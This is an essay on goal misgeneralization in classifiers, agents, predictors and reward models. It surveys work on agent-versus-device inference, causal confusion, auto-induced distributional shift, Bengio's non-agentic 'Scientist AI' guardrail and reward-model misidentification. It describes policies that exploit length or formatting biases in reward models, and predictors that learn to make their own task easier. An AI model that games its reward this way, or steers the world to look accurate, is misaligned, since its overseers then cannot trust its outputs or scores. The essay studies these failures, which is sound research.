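| All 1,024 labelings | 0.308 | 0.001 | 99.7% |
| Two simple detectors | 0.308 | 0.5 | 38% |

The last column assumes that agents and devices have equal prior probability. The classifier counts as an agent in one row and a device in the other, although its ten answers are the same in both. An observer who divides the device prior between the two sets concludes that the classifier is an agent unless more than about 61% of that prior goes to the detectors.

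More photographs don't settle whether the classifier is better described as an agent or a detector. After 100 photographs, the agent description is much better than a list of arbitrary labels, but the background detector still predicts every answer perfectly. The detector does better than the agent only because we assume that agents make occasional mistakes. If the rewarded label earned 10 points instead of 3, *p*(τ | agent) would also be almost exactly 0.5, and the agent and the detectors would tie. The reward "match the background" and the rule "answer according to the background" predict the same labels, so labels can't favor one over the other.

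Armstrong and colleagues' definition does not compare agents with devices. In their version, an agent's goal misgeneralizes if the agent behaves like a maximizer of some reward *R*′ in both training and test, but like a maximizer of the intended reward only in training. If a single label can count as an action, the cow classifier meets this condition with "match the background" as *R*′. But so does a model that stops working, because *R*′ could reward whatever it does. The comparison with devices excludes that model, although it also makes the verdict on the cow classifier depend on the prior. Armstrong and colleagues are not consistent about scope, either. They introduce the problem with a classifier that is supposed to detect tanks but responds to the weather, then describe goal misgeneralization as a failure in reinforcement learning.

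### How one goal can explain many steps

Action over time can break this tie, because the right move then depends on where it leads. Naming one goal square in a grid of 400 takes about 9 bits, while a table listing one of four moves for every square takes 800. The goal can replace the table because an observer with a map can work out the best move from any starting point. If a wall moves, much of the table may have to change, but the goal stays the same. For a classifier, the goal "match the background" is no shorter than the rule "answer according to the background".

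Orseau and colleagues' experiments show the effect on a small scale. In their grid, a system could be an agent heading for one of four colored balloons, or a device that reacts to its last move and the square ahead. There are four possible goals and about 280 trillion possible deterministic devices. When the system went straight to one balloon, the agent description was about 940 times more probable than the device description. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the agent description was about 98,000 times more probable, despite the less direct route, because that balloon was so hard to reach.

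Acting over time isn't enough, though. A system that ran in circles for 25 steps was classified as a device, and so was one that followed the walls. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the wall-follower's path without any goal, even though a person might say that it wants to avoid walls.

The prior still matters for long trajectories. One system headed for a balloon and then turned toward another. It clearly counted as an agent if the observer's model of agents allowed occasional changes of goal, and as a device if the model didn't. Evidence for agency can also accumulate only up to a limit. If the candidate devices include every possible program, one of them is a general planner that takes a goal and computes the moves. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that planner to the description, no matter how long the observer watches. Many steps give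 an observer much better grounds for choosing than ten photographs do, but the choice still depends on what the observer counts as simple.

### Feedback, recovery and harm

Some arguments for requiring action over time don't depend on this test. A spam filter that blocks every message with a link is a good case to try them on, because each of its decisions takes one step but changes something in the world.

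One argument goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which calls behavior purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else. A clock doesn't qualify, even though people design clocks for a purpose, because its movement has no specific end state. A torpedo that seeks its target does qualify, and it works by negative feedback, which means it keeps correcting its course based on the remaining difference between where it is and where it should be.

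The spam filter receives no such correction. It reads a message, returns a label, and gets no information about the result. Its feedback in training concerned spam, and no process ever corrected it for letting a link through. This is a good reason to doubt that the filter pursues an inbox without links, even though it behaves as if it did.

Rosenblueth and colleagues are less strict than the torpedo example implies. They write that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback, but they also have a category for purposeful behavior without feedback during the act. Their example is a snake that strikes at a frog too fast to adjust to anything it sees after the movement begins. The filter's decision is like the strike, because the message guides it at the start and nothing guides it afterwards. A defender of the wide definition could therefore call the filter purposeful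 in this weaker sense. But this comparison overstates the similarity, because a snake that misses can see where the frog went and strike again.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) instead emphasizes recovery from disturbance. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate halfway through, the program will still arrive at 1.414. Similarly, builders who find that a wall has disappeared overnight put up another. Flint says explicitly that a feed-forward face-identification network, which processes each input in a single pass, is not an optimizing system.

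The spam filter also fails this test. If a user moves a blocked message back to the inbox, the filter leaves it there. If a fault changes one of the numbers inside the filter while it processes a message, no later step corrects it. The coin agent does better, because it continues to the right after a detour. In one level, Armstrong and colleagues found it still jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

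Recovery isn't a perfect sign of a goal, however. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley is an optimizing system by Flint's definition, but few people would say it has the wrong goal if someone wanted it on the hillside. A program that finds the lowest point of a curve by algebra, in one step, solves an optimization problem but has no intermediate state to disturb. Flint's definition also applies to whole systems, so a filter could belong to an optimizing system without being one. If users report missed spam and developers correct the filter in response, the inbox tends to return to the state those people want, so the larger system has the intended goal.

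The remaining argument is about harm, which is why Langosco and colleagues worried more about wrong goals than about lost skills. Each of an agent's actions puts it in a position to take the next, so it can build on one mistake to make a worse one. The spam filter can make many mistakes, but blocking a colleague's link today doesn't make blocking a bank's link tomorrow any more serious.

This is a good reason to worry more about agents, but a weak reason to say that only agents can have wrong goals. The harm from a single decision depends on what the decision controls. A filter that blocks an evacuation notice because it links to a map could do more damage than any agent in a video game. And although the filter doesn't pursue anything over time, a fraudster who discovers that it lets through messages without links can exploit the same error repeatedly, adjusting the message each time.

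### Measuring goal-directedness

Later measures give a degree of goal-directedness instead of a choice between agent and device. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes one that explicitly covers classification and other single decisions. An observer picks a decision, an outcome that the decision might aim at, and a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. For each average utility that the system could achieve, the observer finds the most random behavior that achieves it, and then selects the one that best predicts the system's actual decisions. The score is the average log probability that this behavior assigns to those decisions, minus the average that uniform guessing assigns.

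In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is on one side. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores zero.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any utility function that its decisions can't affect. The cow classifier and the spam filter therefore get different results. The classifier's label doesn't affect the grass or the animal, and in the simplest case it doesn't affect anything else. If an observer counted the label itself as part of the outcome, a high score would be uninformative, because any deterministic system gets the maximum score for its own outputs when the observer considers enough utility functions.

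The spam filter's label determines what reaches the reader. Suppose half of all messages contain a link, and the only thing that matters is whether a link reaches the inbox. From this goal, we can predict with certainty that the filter will block messages with links, but we can't predict what it will do with the others, since no link reaches the inbox either way. The filter scores half the maximum, about 0.35. So a one-step model can be partly goal-directed by this measure, and the important distinction is whether its outputs affect the outcome, not whether it acts repeatedly.

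That result is weaker than it looks because the measure compares a goal with chance rather than with a simple rule. A high score therefore can't show that "keep links out" describes the filter better than "block messages with links". MacDermott and colleagues also note that larger decision problems leave more room for evidence of a goal. Their measure is also less suited to cases of goal misgeneralization, because it scores behavior under one set of conditions and can give two nearly identical policies very different scores if they end up in different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying how a system responds to interventions might separate its true goals from goals that merely fit its behavior.

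*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a similar definition of agency, which Zachary Kenton and others proposed in 2023. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if they were aware that their decisions affected the world differently. Suppose a programming error reverses the filter's labels, so the mail program delivers what the filter marks as spam and blocks the rest. A system that aimed to keep links out, and knew of the error, would reverse its answers. The filter cannot represent the change, so it would go on as before. But if someone swapped a trained coin agent's left and right controls, it would probably also keep pressing "right" unless it received more training. A strict reading of the definition excludes both the coin agent and the filter.

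Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 concerns language models, and it usually starts from a known task. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, 0 means it performs at chance, and a negative score means it does worse than chance. A model with poor measuring skills can be fully goal-directed and still build a mediocre tower of blocks. If researchers scored the cow classifier this way on the ten conflicting photographs, its score for the intended task would be negative. That would reveal a systematic error, but not what the classifier was following instead.

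*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's actions with the best possible ones, changes the environment to see whether the behavior holds up, and examines the agent's internal representations. The first two steps can be applied to a classifier by testing it on photographs with the background changed. But each test would still concern a single answer, so the results would not distinguish a classifier that has a goal from one that follows a rule.

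*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further than any of these, concluding that researchers cannot measure goal-directedness objectively and that methods which look inside a model also have trouble drawing the boundary. The ten photographs fit this conclusion well, since the verdict on them changed with the observer's list of devices. The conclusion is less convincing for the system that found its way to a distant balloon, because an observer would need an unusually elaborate device to avoid talking about a goal.

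### A policy is also just a function

Defenders of the wide definition can answer all these requirements with the definition's starting point, that an agent's policy is also a function. Langosco and colleagues' coin agent is an especially clear example. Its network has no memory, so it chooses each action from the current screen alone. In form, it is a classifier that labels each screen with a button to press.

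Someone could save 1,000 unrelated screens from the game and record which button the network outputs for each. The network would then be a non-agentic model with the same weights. If the coin agent has the wrong goal in the game, it seems odd that it should lose that goal when the screens arrive out of order. If it keeps the goal, then a model can have a goal without acting over time.

*Defining AI Agents* runs into a similar difficulty. This 2026 compendium describes a scale for how far a system forms and keeps a stable purpose. At level 0, a system has no representation of a goal and its behavior is "purely reactive". The spam filter belongs there, but a coin agent that reacts to one screen at a time may belong there too. Orseau and colleagues take the opposite view of reactive systems, citing the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well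 even without searching through future moves, and "it wants to win" describes its play far more simply than a long list of weights does.

The best defense of the narrow definition is that the goal belongs to the policy together with its environment. In the game, the button the network picks changes the next screen, which affects the next button it picks. The character ends up at the right-hand end from many starting points, and "go right" describes that result without listing every button. When the screens are shuffled, there is no such result, only a list of buttons, and a rule for choosing buttons describes that list as well as "go right" does.

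This answer is consistent, and Shah and colleagues already attribute goals to models relative to a setting. But it means that whether a model has a goal depends on how it is used as well as on its weights. The same trained network can have a wrong goal in one use and merely a bad rule in another, depending on whether its outputs affect its later inputs. Even a spam filter's outputs can affect its later inputs, if developers retrain it on messages that its own decisions have selected.

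## The same error inside a system that acts repeatedly

If a model's use helps decide whether it has a goal, it helps to compare the same recognition error inside and outside a system that acts. The maze agent that learned to reach a yellow line, then usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, comes close to allowing this comparison. The line's position was random in every training maze, so the agent had to recognize the line instead of relying on where it was. Langosco and colleagues call the problem "observation ambiguity" because several visible features identified the goal in training but later belonged to different objects. They count the agent's choice as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines and not gems.

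### What the maze agents detected

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out what caused this choice. They first noticed that the original test was uneven because the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. So they built a simpler maze with pure colors and no dead ends that would force an agent to cross one object to reach the other. A trained agent reached an object in 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for random moves.

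They then trained 100 agents with the same reward and training procedure, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem, and most still navigated well.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to the network's input, which represents each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either grid. Suppose an agent relies on the green grid and the background is black. Given a red line and a yellow gem, it can't detect the line, so it goes to the gem, which looks like a preference for color. Given a green line and a yellow gem, it can detect both and tends to choose the line, which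 looks like a preference for shape, even though its rule hasn't changed.

This explains only part of the behavior. Among 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, a preference for green lines over red ones went with a preference for the gem over a red line, but the relationship accounted for only 56% of the variation. One agent preferred green lines to red lines and red lines to yellow gems, which reliance on a single grid can't explain. Of another 512 agents, trained to reach a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

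### Whether navigation turns a wrong category into a wrong goal

Suppose someone could remove the part of a maze agent that identifies the target and attach it to a program that prints "line" or "no line". The program would print "line" when shown a yellow gem, an ordinary classification error. Inside the agent, the same error leads it to the gem from many starting points and around whatever walls are in the way. The description "it is going to the gem" then summarizes many moves, as the narrow definition requires.

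Navigation makes it reasonable to say the agent has a goal, but it doesn't cause the error, which occurs when the agent treats the gem as the target. Better navigation would only get it to the gem sooner. This is a thought experiment, because nobody has separated these agents into a detector and a navigator, and their networks may not divide so neatly. Still, the effect of the color grids suggests that detection accounts for much of the choice. If so, under the narrow definition the agent has a wrong goal, while its detector, with identical weights, has only a wrong rule.

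### Supervised models that drive

The maze agents learned from rewards, but a model can also learn to act from labelled examples. In imitation learning, a model learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest version, behavioral cloning, is supervised learning. Each example is an observation, such as the view from a car, and its label is what the expert did at that moment. Once the model is driving, though, each of its outputs affects its next input.

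*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the danger with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings of a human driver, the light is on during most of the braking, so a model that brakes only when the light is on will do well on held-out recordings. On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model never brakes. A second model that can't see the dashboard has to watch for pedestrians instead, so it drives better even though it has less information.

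The brake light is a spurious cue, like the grass in the cow example. A classifier's answers don't change what is in the image, but a driving model's actions help determine whether the light is on. The expert controlled the light during training and the model controls it in deployment, so deploying the model is enough to cause a distribution shift.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the model's observations. In Pong, the action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. Models with this extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as models without it or failed completely. In Pong, the model given the number had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but earned lower rewards when it played.

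They also reproduce results by Dequan Wang and others for models that drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with or without a record of the car's recent path:

| Model | Error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

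The model with more information predicted the expert better but drove worse. The results vary widely, especially for collisions, so the exact ratios mean little, but choosing a model by its accuracy on held-out data would clearly have selected the worse driver.

To remedy this, De Haan and colleagues tested which inputs matter. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, ran it with different subsets, and estimated which inputs went with high rewards. After tens of runs on the two control tasks, this identified the right inputs and recovered most of the lost performance. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number. The method needs either rewards from the environment or an expert who can answer questions about new situations, and asking an expert didn't work on the Atari games. Like the remedies for classifiers, it depends on information from cases where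 the shortcut fails.

Later papers still report the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats imitators that rely on the previous action as a widespread special case of it. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee. If the cup is always next to a bowl during training, the robot may learn to locate the cup by looking at the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses human gaze data to discourage such errors, describes them as common in neural networks.

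These failures show that acting over time isn't enough to turn a shortcut into a wrong goal. The coffee robot might reach skilfully for the place beside the bowl, much as the maze agent goes to the gem. But the car that never brakes isn't heading for anything, and "brake when the light is on" describes its mistake better than any goal would. The training method doesn't determine whether a model has a wrong goal either. A model trained to imitate an expert's routes to a yellow line could presumably go to a yellow gem just as skilfully as one trained with rewards.

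### A spam filter that sorts its own training data

The spam filter that blocks every message with a link can also affect its later inputs. Suppose its developers retrain it each month on the mail it has sorted. They label blocked messages as spam unless a user rescues them, and delivered messages as honest unless a user reports them. Suppose also that users rescue 10% of the honest messages that the filter blocks and report 60% of the spam that gets through.

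In an invented example, each month brings 500 spam messages, 450 of them with links, and 500 legitimate messages, 50 of them with links. Then people start sharing documents by link, and the number of legitimate messages with links rises to 250.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with links that are really spam | 90% | 64% |
| Messages with links that the new training data label as spam | 99% | 96% |
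| Filter's real accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Filter's accuracy according to the recorded labels | 96.5% | 94.5% |

The filter now blocks half of all honest mail, but most of these errors go unrecorded. Users rescue only 25 of the 250 honest messages it blocks, and the other 225 enter the training data labeled as spam. Retraining on these labels will train the next version to block messages with links too.

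The rule against links persists because the filter assigns labels, users overlook most of its mistakes, and the training procedure fits whatever labels it receives. No part of this process aims to preserve the rule. A filter that wrongly blocked messages for some other reason would contaminate its training data in the same way.

Retraining also changes the type of failure. The first version may have learned its rule from correct labels, which makes it a candidate for goal misgeneralization. The next version learns the same rule from labels that agree with it, so the rule scores well on the developers' own measure. By Langosco and colleagues' criterion, the fault then lies in the training signal. Two filters could therefore block the same messages and still be different types of failure because of where their labels came from.

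### When training rewards a change in the data

The filter could also change the mail itself. If honest senders get no reply to messages with links, some will stop including them, and links will become a better sign of spam. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can do better either by predicting more accurately or by making the world easier to predict. It uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes in the data caused by an algorithm's own behavior. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

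Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior *present* if the behavior would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner wouldn't learn the behavior more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Otherwise the incentive is *revealed*, although the learner may still fail to *pursue* it. Discouraging honest people from sending links would improve the spam filter's performance, so that incentive is present, but ordinary retraining hides it because each update only fits labels that already exist.

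The researchers built two simple tests to find out when such incentives are revealed. In the supervised test, a model with no inputs repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Predicting zero for each minimizes the expected error in the current round. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current round's expected squared error and removes the other number's entire variance from the next round's. If that variance is large enough, the worse prediction lowers the total error across the two rounds.

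The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Whatever the agent did last time, defecting earns it half a point more in the current round than cooperating. But an agent that always defects gets −1/2 in every round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the learning algorithm to maximize only the immediate reward, so an agent passes the test if it keeps defecting.

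Models trained with ordinary algorithms alone passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues also kept the same loss formula but added population-based training, which trains several models side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. These models often failed, particularly in large populations. A model that happened to predict above 0.5 made its own later rounds easier, so it scored better at the next comparison and was more likely to be copied.

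Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, also failed in three of five runs of the game, even without selection among a population of models. In those runs, it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its previous move, so cooperation tended to coincide with the higher rewards that follow earlier cooperation. The algorithm then credited the current move with those rewards. Much as in the brake light example, the agent's own behavior created the misleading correlation.

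Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which a classifier chose which type of article to show first. By design, each choice increased users' interest in similar articles and affected how likely they were to return. Population-based training made the classifier accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. This extra change occurred only with classifiers that were over 60% accurate. Often only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps.

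The researchers mostly prevented the effect in the two simple tests by moving models between copies of the environment, so that one model's sacrifice benefited another. This didn't work in the news simulation. These are all toy environments, and although the simulation shows that such an incentive can matter in recommendation, it doesn't measure how much it matters in any real service.

The supervised test is especially relevant to classifiers because the trained model only has to learn a pair of predictions, which is too simple to include a plan for making its future task easier. The pressure to make that task easier comes from the selection process, which keeps models whose earlier predictions improved their later results. Krueger and colleagues treat this as a specification problem, since the measure rewarded a means that the designers didn't want. It therefore isn't goal misgeneralization,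 but it shows that repeated selection can make a simple predictor behave as if it were planning for its future. A company that ran several spam filters for a month and kept the one with the best recorded accuracy would create the same kind of pressure.

### A predictor designed to have no goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and others propose to avoid the dangers of misaligned agents by building a powerful system that only predicts. This "Scientist AI" would have a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. People could use the system for research, or as a guardrail that blocks an agent's proposed action if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

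The paper identifies three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree: intelligence, the ability to affect the world (affordances), and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another. It argues that dangerous agency needs all three. A non-agentic system can therefore be intelligent. The design removes goal-directedness and limits the system's actions to reporting probabilities.

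On this account, an ordinary classifier trained to give the correct labels high probability has no goal, but one that artificially gives double weight to one class has a preference. If developers count errors on cows twice, the classifier should answer "cow" whenever the real probability of a cow is above one third, instead of one half. This bias favors an answer and is unrelated to grass. An unweighted classifier could rely entirely on the ground and still have no goal in this sense, so the account treats the cow classifier's failure as a prediction error.

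The Scientist AI also keeps no memory between queries, which should prevent it from tracking its situation or carrying out a long plan. That isn't enough by itself, because the environment can keep track instead. The coin and maze agents have no memory either, but the game tracks their position and shows it on the next screen. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a user could turn the predictor into an agent in a similar way, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers, and feeding back the results.

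A prediction can also influence events without any such loop, for example if an election forecast changes how people vote. Several different forecasts might each come true if published, so the system could choose among them. One proposed safeguard is to ask the system for the probability of an event in a hypothetical world where nobody sees the answer. Another is to train only on a fixed set of data, because a system rewarded for long-term accuracy could increase its reward by making the world more predictable.

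### Errors that a predictor without goals could still make

The Scientist AI averages over all the theories that fit its data, weighted by their probability, instead of settling on one. This should help with shortcuts. If "cows are the animals on grass" and "cows are the animals with this shape" were equally probable, the system would give a cow on a beach a 50% chance of being a cow, whereas an ordinary classifier might confidently label it a camel. But training with limited computing power could miss a good theory or get its details wrong. The paper proposes confidence intervals and cautious thresholds for such errors.

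More computing power would not remove every shortcut. The system favors theories that take less information to state, halving a theory's initial probability for each extra bit. If both theories fit the data equally well but the grass theory is 10 bits shorter, the odds in its favor are 1,024 to 1. Even a perfect calculation then gives the label "cow" a probability of about 0.1% for the cow on the beach. Data on farming or animal anatomy might well rule out the grass theory, so a predictor with broad knowledge would probably avoid this mistake. It could still make the same kind of mistake on a subject where its data contain no such evidence.

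*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal into a formal argument. It calls a predictor "disinterested" if the effects of its predictions do not influence its training. Training may use only the fixed data and the initial probabilities, and developers may not choose between versions of the model by how well they perform after deployment. If developers follow this rule, they avoid the selection that made Krueger and colleagues' predictors fail.

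The central result limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one likely to cause a specified harm even behind a guardrail:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by their training loss, before training has favored any of them. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could make them at most 100 times more common, the probability would be no higher than 1 in 10,000. The inequality is useful only if *R* and *C* are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but have not measured either in a trained system.

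They expect *R* to be small because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many queries, or by a very large amount. They expect *C* to be small because training does not directly favor such a pattern. The guarantee does not cover uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

Shortcuts challenge this argument because they can produce coordinated errors even in a model that has no aim. The spam filter makes the same mistake on every honest message with a link. Similarly, a guardrail that had learned to recognize danger by certain words could underestimate the harm in every plan that avoided them. Bengio and colleagues allow for accidental links between dangerous behavior and features that training favors, and they include the effect of these links in *C*. But experience with image classifiers suggests that training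 often favors simple, misleading features, so *C* may not be small. And if the data support the shortcut, even a predictor that matches the ideal calculation will make the error. The paper explicitly leaves open whether that calculation would recognize the relevant hazards.

Bengio and colleagues also consider the objection that an optimizer with its own goal could arise inside the predictor. They reply that it would either show up in the system's explanations or have to maintain a pattern of errors that is rare and hard to sustain. They concede that the system could hold beliefs it can't express in words, so examining its explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem. The proposal also has practical gaps. For instance, it depends on separating the fact that someone made a claim from whether the claim is true, but the paper sets requirements for this step without giving a complete algorithm.

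*AI Safety* (2026) supports the approach but treats the predictor as one component of a larger safety system. In its example, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor estimates what might happen if it does. Independent verification and operational controls supplement that estimate. These checks could catch a predictor's shortcut if they don't rely on the same misleading feature.

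## Reward models, whose errors become another system's goal

A reward model, like the predictors just described, takes no actions. Its errors can still direct another system's behavior, because developers use its scores to choose that system's outputs or to train it. It otherwise closely resembles a classifier. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) call their reward models classifiers because each one predicts which of two responses follows an instruction better.

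### How comparisons become scores

To train a reward model, developers collect prompts with two answers each and record which answer people preferred. The model reads a prompt with one answer and returns a number, *r*. It scores the two answers separately, and the difference between the scores gives the predicted probability that people prefer answer *a* to answer *b*:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

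Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. As with the cow classifier, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which here is the one people preferred. The loss is 0.13 if that answer leads by 2 points and 2.13 if it trails by 2.

The comparisons constrain only the differences between scores, so adding 10 points to every answer to the same prompt changes no prediction. A more serious problem is that many different reward functions can explain the same comparisons, and collecting more comparisons doesn't necessarily help. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a misleading feature can then be impossible to tell from a relevant one.

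Developers use a reward model's scores in two main ways. They can generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. They can also use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, to train a language model, called the policy, to write answers that score well.

### A length bonus that hardly matters until something optimizes it

Suppose a reward model has learned to score answers by the formula

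*r* = quality + 0.01 × number of words,

where quality runs from 0 to 5 and is all that people care about. The model might learn this if the better answers in its training data were usually a little longer as well. Every 100 words then count for as much as one point of quality.

This does little harm among ordinary answers. An extra 50 words adds half a point to an answer's score, so a 200-word answer of quality 4 scores 6, and a 250-word answer of quality 3 scores 5.5. The better answer still scores higher, although its predicted chance of being preferred is 62% instead of the 73% that quality alone would give. If every pair of test answers differs by at least one point of quality and by no more than 50 words, the reward model's test accuracy is 100%.

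But 800 extra words add 8 points, which is more than the whole quality scale. A worthless answer of 1,000 words scores 10, while a perfect answer of 200 words scores 7.

This matters more the harder someone searches for a high score. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains 800 words of padding and the rest are all about the same length. A padded answer always gets the highest score, and the chance of generating at least one rises from 0.4% with four answers to 63% with 1,000.

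Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the policy's original behavior, and a number called β sets its strength. The policy that does best under this arrangement gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(*r*/β),

where exp(*r*/β) is *e* raised to the power *r*/β. If 0.1% of the original policy's answers are padded, the share after training is:

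| β | Padding doesn't affect quality | Padded answers have quality 0, the others 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 2% |
| 0.5 | more than 99.9% | 29% |
| 0.25 | more than 99.9% | 99% |

With a weak enough penalty, a policy that almost always wrote perfect answers learns to write almost only worthless ones. Multiplying every score by 4 has the same effect as cutting the penalty weight β from 1 to 0.25, but it doesn't change how any pair is ranked. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, two reward models can agree on every ranking and still produce different policies.

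The calculation assumes that the formula holds for answers far longer than any in the training data. A real reward model's scores might level off or fall for such answers. Developers can't tell from the comparisons whether this would happen, because the comparisons contain no answers that long.

### Accurate reward models that trained bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports this gap between test accuracy and results in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons generated from a known true reward, then used its scores to train a policy. They trained another policy directly on the true reward.

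| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success of policy trained on its scores | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the unsuccessful policy higher than the successful one, so poor reinforcement learning doesn't explain the failures. In the reaching task, the unsuccessful policy scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4.

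In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to use the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them. The two agree while the spoon is in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps improving after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot learned to move it toward the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, a slight correlation between speed and reward was enough to make the robot fold its arm and spin faster than in any training example. Yet on the test data, the reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach.

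Tien and colleagues use "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward has low test error but a policy that optimizes it does badly by the true reward. Test accuracy was also not a reliable way to choose between reward models. When the comparisons contained errors, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. Penalizing the robot for straying from the reward model's training data made performance worse, apparently because the robot could exploit the penalty too.

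The failure in one of their experiments has a different cause. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food, and it succeeded only 4.0% of the time. A policy that also couldn't observe the food but learned from the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time. The reward model lacked information it needed for the intended task, so under the wide definition its failure would count as lost capability.

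Reward models for language are harder to study, because there is no known true reward. Clymer and colleagues used instructions for which one response was clearly better. They trained LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, to judge responses to one kind of instruction and tested it on another kind, repeating this for 69 pairs. Some of the reward models generalized well. One trained on Python programming problems was 84% accurate on questions about US history.

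It did much worse on tests for particular mistakes. In one, the instruction forbade a certain kind of response but mentioned that the responder would receive $100 for giving one. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the disobedient response higher. Average accuracy over all 69 tests was 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Clymer and colleagues also tuned the model directly on up to 650 examples of each new kind of instruction, after which accuracy came close to 100% in most cases. This is nearly the test of capability that the wide definition requires, and the reward models mostly passed it, though the tuning may have taught them something new.

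It is less clear that they were doing some other task well. In 70% of cases, they chose the response that was more predictable under the original language model. "Pick the more predictable text" describes the reward models slightly better than "pick the response that follows the instruction", but still not very well. The researchers also found little evidence that the models had learned predictability as a shortcut from the training comparisons.

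### Length, flattery and format in recent reward models

Answers that are long, flattering or in list form may be better on average, so it is hard to say when a reward model gives these features too much weight. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers so that, as far as possible, only one feature changed. They tested four reward models and three general language models that served as judges, and compared their choices with the majority vote of three people on each of 100 pairs per feature.

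The reward models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the version with a list or similar structure 89.5% of the time. The high rate for structure is less of a concern because people liked structure too, and the models disagreed with them in only about 15% of those pairs. Disagreement was highest for unnecessary jargon and vague answers, at over 50%, and was 39.4% across all features and models.

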